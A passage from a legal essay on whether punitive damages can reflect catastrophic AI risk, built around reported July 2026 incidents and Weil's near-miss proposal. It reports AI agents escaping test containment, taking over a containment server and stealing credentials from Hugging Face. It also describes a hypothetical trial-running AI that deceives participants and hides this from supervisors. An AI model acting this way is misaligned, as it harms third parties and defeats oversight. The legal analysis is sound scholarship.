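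This leaves a gap, because a company that never examines its records has nothing to disclose. Anthropic examined its records only after OpenAI's disclosure, when some of the intrusions were already months old. The fault rules have to address the failure to look, because the multiplier cannot punish it without also punishing disclosure.

California's suit raises the possibility that some victims still do not know they were harmed. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but had publicly reported 27 incidents by the time of the suit. IBTimes UK cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claim. An OpenAI spokesman said in October that the company had notified affected organizations (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). If OpenAI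 identified a victim and deliberately said nothing, that victim would have the best argument for a higher ratio based on hidden injury.

### A worked example: Hugging Face against OpenAI

Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI under section 502. The middle column below comes from the two companies' published accounts. The right-hand column is inference.

| Hurdle | What the companies have reported | Inference |
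|---|---|---|
| Claim | Agents ran code on production servers and took credentials; Hugging Face rebuilt machines | Enough damage for section 502, and probably for trespass |
| Knowledge | OpenAI told its agents to attack test targets, not Hugging Face | "Knowingly" is doubtful unless managers knew that agents were reaching outside systems |
| Fault | Staff saw warnings in May and June; responders found a server takeover on July 5; tests resumed on July 7 | Negligence is likely; conscious disregard by a managing agent is unproven |
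| Size | Staff worked around the clock with outside specialists | The loss is well above $25,000, so the small-harm exception is unavailable |
| Detection | Hugging Face found the intrusion within days; OpenAI identified itself on July 20 | Neither the injury nor the culprit stayed hidden long enough to matter |

Hugging Face's best evidence of fault is OpenAI's decision to resume testing. By July 5, OpenAI's responders knew that its agents could take over a server meant to help contain them. OpenAI resumed the tests two days later with the filters still off, and one of the models involved had been trained to be unusually persistent. A jury might see this as a gamble with other people's systems, much as the motel gambled when it rented rooms it had marked for treatment.

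OpenAI would point out that during the same two days its staff shut the server down, revoked credentials, repaired the weaknesses they had found and warned the software's maker. The agents then got out through a different weakness that nobody had known about. A company that tries to fix a danger and fails has usually been careless at worst, whereas the motel refused to spend $500 on spraying.

The case would probably depend on who approved the restart and what that person had been told. If an executive knew about the unauthorized internet access in May, resuming the tests would look much more like conscious disregard of the risk to outsiders. If the reports reached only engineers, OpenAI would have the better argument under California's rule about managing agents. On the published facts alone, clear and convincing proof of malice seems unlikely. Hugging Face could use OpenAI's factual admissions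 at trial, but California's rules of evidence would generally bar it from using OpenAI's later security improvements to prove fault.

The amount of the loss also has to be guessed. If 20 employees worked on the response for two 40-hour weeks at $100 an hour, and the forensic firm charged $100,000, the loss would be $260,000. Courts have rarely upheld double-digit ratios on losses of that size. At 9:1, Hugging Face could expect at most $2.34 million in punitive damages, and a court might well allow much less. A punitive award equal to the $100 million that Delangue asked OpenAI to commit would be about 385 times the loss. Hugging Face would have to prove more than $11 million in damage to bring that award within 9:1.

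Comparing the award with official penalties would not settle much either, because it is unclear how to count violations. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the whole intrusion is one violation, the penalty is trivial. If each of the roughly 17,600 separate actions that Hugging Face's investigators recovered counts, it is $44 million per defendant. The same uncertainty applies to the criminal fine under section 502, which is at most $10,000 for a serious violation.

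## Whether catastrophic risk behind a small harm can raise the ratio

Most of the harm from the July 2026 intrusions seems to have been the expense of staff time and rebuilding machines. A victim might argue that the same loss of control could have shut down a hospital or a power grid, and that the jury should punish the developer for that danger as well as for the actual losses. The small-harm exception seems to help this argument because it already lets courts go above 9:1 when an outrageous act does little damage. But most of the potential damage would have fallen on people outside the lawsuit.

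### The case for punishing near misses

A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to guard against harm beyond that. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose among three levels of precaution. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures, assuming the developer must pay for any harm it causes until its money runs out.

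| Precautions | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Full expected cost to society | Developer's own expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The developer does best with the basic precautions, although they cost society about $1.6 billion more than the comprehensive ones. A larger judgment after the catastrophe would not change this incentive, because the developer would already be bankrupt. If the catastrophe were bad enough, there might be no court left to enter one.

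*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts make developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, would add punitive damages when an AI system causes a harm that its developer can afford to pay for, in a way that suggests the system could have caused a catastrophe. He calls such cases near misses or warning shots. The goal, according to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

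Weil's main example, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), is an AI system running a clinical trial. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people and hides this from its supervisors. The drug then injures 100 participants, who lose $100,000 each. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would divide that sum among the plaintiffs, so that each receives $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times their compensatory damages.

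In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said that the award should depend on how far precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. He does not want developers to pay for every danger their products pose whenever anything goes wrong. Tying the award to those precautions would help his proposal in court, because *State Farm* bars punishment for conduct unlike the conduct that hurt the plaintiff.

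The scheme also works only if near misses are common. Let *C* be the cost of the catastrophe, *p* its probability, and *q* the probability of a near miss that ends in a judgment. For the developer to expect to pay *p* × *C*, the award *A* must satisfy *q* × *A* = *p* × *C*, which gives

*A* = *C* / (*q*/*p*)

Here *q*/*p* is the expected number of near misses per catastrophe. This explains Weil's figures in *Your AI Breaks It?*. He estimates that punitive damages could deal with catastrophes 1,000 times larger than the maximum insurable loss if there were 1,000 near misses for each one. With only 10, he doubts that they would deter the most extreme risks. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies currently top out at around $10 billion. On that figure, punitive damages could cover losses up to $10 trillion with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but only $100 billion with 10.

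Weil does not claim that current law allows any of this. He accepts that courts are reluctant to approve high multiples of compensatory damages, and that punitive damages require malice or recklessness, which he thinks plaintiffs could rarely prove against an AI developer. He would like states to drop that requirement for these cases. In an AXRP interview, he called it pretty unlikely that courts would make the change themselves. State courts would have to rewrite their own rules, and the U.S. Supreme Court would have to accept that developers had adequate notice.

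### An argument from the exception

Weil does not rely on the small-harm exception, beyond remarking that some precedents support high ratios. A plaintiff who can prove recklessness might still try to use the exception to reach something like his result under existing law. The argument would go like this:

1. The plaintiff's harm was small.
2. The defendant's conduct was egregious because it risked a catastrophe.
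3. Due process permits a high ratio when an egregious act does little harm.
4. The punitive award may therefore reflect the catastrophe that the defendant risked.

The conclusion does not follow even when all the premises are true in the same case, because allowing a high ratio does not determine what the extra money is for.

#### How small a near miss must be

Weil's near misses include any harm that a developer can pay for without going bankrupt, which for a large company could mean billions of dollars. The exception has mostly helped plaintiffs with losses of $12,000 or less. The plaintiffs in Weil's clinical-trial example lost $100,000 each, so they would fall outside it. At 9:1, each could receive $900,000 in punitive damages, or $90 million in total, which is less than a twentieth of the $2 billion that Weil wants the developer to pay.

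The condition is also a poor measure of risk. Suppose one person in the trial had a rash that cost $5,000 to treat and another had a heart attack that cost $500,000. Both injuries show the same thing about the AI system, but only the first plaintiff could use the exception. A court that used it to make developers pay for catastrophic risk would allow a much higher ratio when victims were lightly hurt than when they were badly hurt.

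#### When danger makes conduct egregious

A plaintiff has good authority for arguing that danger to strangers makes a defendant's conduct more reprehensible. In *Philip Morris*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a lawyer may argue that conduct that hurt nobody else still "posed a grave risk to the public". Reckless disregard for other people's health or safety is also one of the *State Farm* reprehensibility factors. A jury may therefore hear that a harm was a near miss and blame the developer more for it.

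However, blame depends on the probability of a loss as well as its size. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $50 trillion has an expected cost of $50 million, and so does an even chance of losing $100 million. A court would find it much easier to call the second risk reckless. According to a treatise that Ramakrishnan cites, the modern standard for punitive damages includes conscious disregard of a known and substantial risk, and a defendant will argue that a one-in-a-million risk is not substantial.

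A plaintiff could answer that the tolerable level of risk depends on how severe the harm could be and how much it would have cost to avoid the risk. A developer that knowingly skipped a $10,000 check on a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing millions of people would look at least as bad as the motel in *Mathias*. The case is harder if the only way to avoid the risk was not to release the system.

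Weil thinks that negligence law concerns the precautions a developer takes, not its decision to build a dangerous system. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can and do treat releasing a product that is too dangerous to sell as negligent. He adds that a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended a release by saying that it could not reduce the risk of egregiously dangerous behavior. His reply seems right where the developer admits that it knew the risk. In most cases the developer will deny knowing, and then Weil's pessimism about proving recklessness is justified.

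#### What a high ratio makes up for

Courts and commentators have given three main reasons for allowing high ratios on small harms: the plaintiff needs an incentive to sue, the compensation may leave out part of the harm to her, and the defendant may often escape liability. In each case, the higher ratio makes up for a weakness in enforcing the law against the wrong done to the plaintiff. This leaves open whether any of these reasons also justifies a higher ratio when the conduct endangered other people.

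The need to encourage lawsuits soon stops justifying a larger award. A $744,000 punitive award, which is 37.2 times a $20,000 loss, would pay a lawyer on a one-third fee $248,000. Raising the award to $50 million might attract better lawyers, but a $20,000 case would be worth bringing for much less. In *Exxon*, the U.S. Supreme Court made a similar point that class actions can make a suit worthwhile without a high ratio for each plaintiff.

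Harm that compensatory damages miss does not justify a higher ratio here either. The Mathias siblings suffered an indignity that $5,000 may not have covered, and a larger sum could recognize it. But a hacked company does not suffer a greater indignity because the agent that read its files could also have attacked a water system. The company also has no claim to be paid for the danger to that system's customers.

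The escape-from-liability rationale comes closest to supporting a higher ratio. Weil's central point is that a developer will never pay for a catastrophe, much as the surgeon who falsified a chart might never pay for a damaged nerve. But a court can justify the surgeon's multiplier by the harm to a single victim, while the developer's would have to rest on potential harm to millions of other people it would never pay.

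#### From a worse wrong to a larger number

The conclusion's meaning depends on the word "reflect". It may mean that a jury can punish the wrong to the plaintiff more severely because it put the public in danger, which the law already allows. It may instead mean that a jury can put a dollar value on the danger and add that sum to the verdict, which the law very probably does not allow.

The U.S. Supreme Court explained the difference in *Philip Morris* by comparing it to the sentencing of repeat offenders. A judge who gives a longer sentence to someone with a record treats the new crime as worse because of the old ones, but does not punish the old ones again. Similarly, evidence of danger to others can show that the wrong to the plaintiff was worse, but the danger is not punished as a separate offense.

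One way to tell whether a jury based its award on blame or on the size of the risk is to imagine twice as many people at risk. A developer that risks ten million lives is hardly twice as blameworthy as one that risks five million, so an award based on blame should barely change, while an award that prices the risk would double. If a plaintiff's expert multiplies a probability by a number of deaths and asks the jury to award the result, the developer would have a strong objection.

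The ratio guidepost supports the same conclusion, because it counts only actual or potential harm to the plaintiff. *Gore* had seemed to leave some room for a broader measure, since the Court remarked that BMW's conduct had not threatened Gore "or any other BMW purchaser" with additional harm. In *Philip Morris*, the majority said that *Gore* had not decided whether punitive damages may punish a defendant for injuries to nonparties, and held that they may not.

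### The best replies

A plaintiff's strongest answer to *Philip Morris* is that a near miss injures nobody outside the lawsuit. The rule there concerns injury that the defendant "inflicts" on strangers, and two of the Court's reasons depend on actual victims. First, Philip Morris could not question absent smokers about what they knew, whereas an AI developer can bring its own experts to dispute the probability of a catastrophe. Second, the absent smokers might have sued later, but nobody will sue over a catastrophe that did not happen. The developer would therefore not pay twice for it, at least if only one near-miss plaintiff collected.

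The Court's worry about guesswork applies even more to a near miss, because jurors would have to guess whether there would have been any victims at all. It would be strange to let a jury punish a company for hypothetical deaths when it may not punish the company for the actual deaths of other smokers. The argument that catastrophic risk can raise the ratio is still serious because the Court has never ruled on it, but the Court would have to narrow *Philip Morris* considerably to accept it.

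The dissents in that case offer another reply. Justice Stevens described punitive damages as a sanction for the public harm that a defendant's conduct "has caused or threatened", and argued that a murderer whose bomb also injures dozens of bystanders deserves a heavier punishment than one who hurts only his target. By the same reasoning, using a bomb that could have killed a crowd deserves a heavier punishment than using a small explosive, even if each injures only one person. Most people would agree, but a court would still have to decide how much heavier the punishment should be. Criminal law also often imposes modest penalties for dangerous conduct that causes little harm, as with the small Illinois fine in *Mathias*.

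Justice Ginsburg's dissent, which Justices Scalia and Thomas joined, is more useful to plaintiffs. She thought the proper question was what harm Philip Morris had been "prepared to inflict" on the public, a phrase the majority also quoted from the Oregon court with apparent acceptance. A plaintiff could similarly ask what harm an AI developer was prepared to risk. That question fits easily within reprehensibility, and a jury could answer it without calculating anything.

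At trial, the defendant, Philip Morris, proposed a jury instruction that would have told jurors they could consider harm to others in deciding what a "reasonable relationship" between the punishment and the harm to Williams was. This seems to let danger to others affect the ratio. But Justice Ginsburg could not see what use a jury could properly make of the instruction, and the majority described it without approving its wording, so it is weak support for a higher ratio.

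### Justice Ginsburg's question

Justice Ginsburg came back to the issue a year later in *Exxon*. "Should the magnitude of the risk increase the ratio," she asked, "and, if so, by how much?" Her example was the attempt by Joseph Hazelwood, captain of the *Exxon Valdez*, to rock the tanker free after it hit the reef, which could have spilled more oil and sunk the ship. The tanker had been carrying 53 million gallons and lost 11 million, so another 42 million might have gone into the sound.

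Justice Breyer agreed that the damage could easily have been much worse. He would have upheld the full $2.5 billion, about five times the compensation, but mainly because the jury could have found that Exxon knowingly let a relapsed alcoholic command its tankers. He thought a spill was "only a matter of time" on those facts.

The majority limited the award to 1:1 and did not answer Ginsburg's question. The Court was setting a maritime rule for a reckless company that gained nothing from its conduct and whose victims recovered a great deal, and it did not consider a small harm that had nearly been a disaster. The result could still be read as a "no", since the justices knew how much oil had stayed in the ship. Ginsburg offered no answer either. She raised the question to show that a court that fixes one ratio will soon have to fix others, and she thought Congress should set them.

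The second half of her question is the harder one. Some legislatures have given partial answers, which the Court described in its footnotes as they stood at the time:

| State | When a higher limit applies | Limit on a $20,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | The defendant acted solely for unreasonable financial gain, and its managers knew that the conduct was unreasonably dangerous and very likely to injure | $2 million |
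| Alaska | The defendant acted for financial gain, and its policymakers knew the adverse consequences | $7 million, or four times the defendant's gain if that is more |
| Oklahoma | The defendant acted intentionally and maliciously, and the conduct threatened life | None |

All three states allow heavier punishment for especially dangerous or calculated conduct, but none bases the amount on the size of the risk. Florida's condition would also exclude most near misses, since a one-in-a-million catastrophe is not a likely injury. Oklahoma's condition would probably exclude them too, because it requires malice. The state's limit for reckless conduct that does $20,000 of harm was only $100,000.

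### A worked example: a $20,000 harm and a $50 trillion risk

Suppose that an AI agent escapes from a test and damages a small clinic's computers. The clinic spends $20,000 on repairs and proves that the developer's managers knowingly ignored a warning. The clinic's expert testifies that the same failure carried a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe costing $50 trillion. These figures are invented. A loss of $50 trillion is equivalent to five million deaths at $10 million per life, roughly the value that American regulators use.

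A court that applied the exception as generously as the Seventh Circuit did in *Mathias* would allow punitive damages of 37.2 times the loss, or $744,000. That is about 1.5 percent of the value of the risk, which is a millionth of $50 trillion, or $50 million (2,500 times the loss).

Even $744,000 would exceed every award with a ratio above 9:1 in the small-loss cases in the Goldman and Levin survey. The table compares $50 million with sums that courts have allowed, including some for much larger losses.

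| Case | Compensation | Punitive award allowed | $50 million as a multiple of the award |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mathias*, each plaintiff | $5,000 | $186,000 | 269 |
| *ASARCO* | $1 (nominal) | $299,999 | 167 |
| *Adeli* | $20,201 | $500,000 | 100 |
| *Lewellen*, one defendant | $25,000 | $1 million | 50 |
| *Phelps* | $176,361.64 | $2 million | 25 |
| *Campbell*, on remand | $1 million | $9 million | 5.5 |

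The clinic would need about $5.6 million in compensatory damages to bring $50 million in punitive damages within 9:1. *Adeli* is the most useful comparison because the loss was almost the same and the clinic would be asking for 100 times as much.

The result also depends almost entirely on the probability.

| Chance of catastrophe | Price of the risk | Ratio to a $20,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $500 million | 25,000:1 |
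| 1 in 1 million | $50 million | 2,500:1 |
| 1 in 10 million | $5 million | 250:1 |
| 1 in 100 million | $500,000 | 25:1 |
| 1 in 1 billion | $50,000 | 2.5:1 |

An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 100 million would support an award of a size that courts have already allowed, and an expert who puts it at one in 100,000 would support one a thousand times larger. No test that a developer could run today would reliably show jurors which expert is right. They would have to guess, and the Court in *Philip Morris* was troubled by such "near standardless" guessing.

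Weil responds that anyone who wants to reduce AI risk, including a regulator, has to estimate how large it is, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how one system failed. He also told AXRP that juries already put figures on pain and suffering, and that noisy estimates are good enough if they are unbiased. These are reasonable points about deterrence on average, but the Due Process Clause protects each defendant in its own case. If a developer pays $500 million because one jury guessed too high, another jury's low guess in a different case does not correct the error.

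The $50 million figure may be wrong even on Weil's own reasoning, because it assumes that the developer was certain to face a near-miss judgment. If the chance was only one in ten, the formula given earlier produces $500 million. If ten clinics sued over the same escape, they would have to share the award, or the developer would pay for the same risk ten times. A court hearing the first case would have no good way to know how many others were coming.

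Valuing the catastrophe is also difficult because, as Weil pointed out to AXRP, almost no state lets anyone recover the value of a dead person's life to that person. Relatives can sue for what they lost, but a catastrophe that killed everyone quickly would leave no relatives, so a literal application of the rule would set compensation for human extinction at zero. Weil doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would go that far, and he is probably right. Still, a court that valued catastrophic deaths at $10 million each would be using a measure that it does not apply to an ordinary death.

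The clinic's owner would have difficulty avoiding *Philip Morris* by arguing that she could have been one of the five million victims. The ratio may include harm that the defendant nearly caused the plaintiff, and at the regulators' figure of $10 million for her life, a $50 million award would be only 5:1. But the Eighth Circuit counts potential harm only if it was reasonably likely. If she instead discounts the $10 million by the one-in-a-million chance of the catastrophe, she adds only $10 to the denominator, even assuming the catastrophe was certain to include her.

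Catastrophic danger would still matter in the clinic's case. A judge who might otherwise have cut the award to $180,000, a 9:1 ratio, could reasonably allow $500,000 because the managers had ignored a warning about something that could have killed people. That evidence would help show why the act was particularly egregious, and the award would stay within the range courts have accepted for such acts.

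### Would near-miss awards make developers more careful?

Weil's critics doubt that lawsuits are the right way to control catastrophic risk. They mostly do not discuss the constitutional ratio, but their objections bear on whether a court should extend the exception to help control that risk.

Weil wrote his 2024 article in reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought that tort law should mostly fill gaps until the government regulates AI properly. Ramakrishnan has since developed the criticism at length. He worries that the threat of tort suits gives a developer a reason not to look for dangers, because its test results can be used as evidence that it knew about them and expose it to punitive damages.

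This objection is especially strong against near-miss awards. Suppose the developer in the clinic's case had run a careful study and put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. The study would have given the plaintiff both proof that the developer knew of the risk and a probability to multiply by the potential harm. If the developer had never studied the risk, the clinic would have had to rely on a hired expert. Weil would have juries ask what the developer *should* have thought the risk was, which would remove some of the advantage of not studying it. Some advantage would remain, because jurors are likely to trust a company's own estimate more than an outsider's, and current law requires conscious disregard before they can award punitive damages.

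Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence handles catastrophic risk better than strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm however careful it was. If careful companies can escape liability, even one that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has an incentive to be careful. His own figures suggest that this incentive is limited. With basic precautions, the developer with $5 billion in assets faces an expected loss of at most $50 million, so it would not spend much more than that to avoid liability. Advanced precautions cost an extra $40 million and might be worth buying if they were sure to satisfy a jury. Comprehensive precautions cost an extra $190 million, so a company concerned only with liability would not buy them under either rule. Weil's idea, or the direct regulation that Ramakrishnan prefers, could therefore still be useful.

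Ramakrishnan does not want to abolish punitive damages, and he notes that compensatory damages alone can give companies too little reason to take care. He cites Weil's paper under its newer title, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review*, 2027). The paper still pairs strict liability with punitive damages. The two agree that compensatory damages may not be enough, but they disagree about how large a role juries should play.

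A different objection concerns timing. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, supported a federal moratorium on state AI rules and thought it too early to rely on existing tort law while AI norms are still forming. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, disagreed. Frazier's point has a constitutional version, because due process requires fair notice of how severe a punishment might be. A developer can learn from *Mathias* and *Adeli* that a small but outrageous wrong may cost it several hundred thousand dollars, but no reported case gives notice that the same wrong might cost $50 million because of a disaster that never occurred.

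### What a statute could change

Weil suggested to AXRP that a statute announcing near-miss damages in advance might satisfy the Supreme Court's concern about notice, and the Ninth Circuit's deference to the Title VII cap in *ASARCO* gives this idea some support. He also warned that when legislatures change tort law, they almost always do so to limit liability.

Even with notice, a statute that told jurors to award a private plaintiff the value of the danger to everyone else would raise the *Philip Morris* objection, because it would punish the defendant for something other than the wrong to that plaintiff. That due process objection would weaken as the statute better defined the risk and the defenses to it, because the developer could contest the charge like any other.

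In his 2024 paper, Weil also proposed sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. That would answer the complaint that a clinic with a $20,000 repair bill has no claim to $50 million. But the larger the share that goes to a public purpose, the more the award looks like a government fine. Justice Stevens thought that Oregon's share of the smoking award was a reason to treat the award like a criminal sanction. He would have applied the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines to punitive damages regardless of who received them.

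A legislature could avoid most of these difficulties by setting a fine for developers who knowingly expose the public to catastrophic danger. The state would openly enforce the public's interest, and developers would have notice of the amount. The fine would also help private plaintiffs, since the third *Gore* guidepost compares a punitive award with the civil penalties for similar misconduct. If the fine for ignoring a warning like the clinic's were $5 million, a $744,000 punitive award would look modest. Without one, the clinic would have to compare its award with the much smaller penalties for ordinary computer crime.
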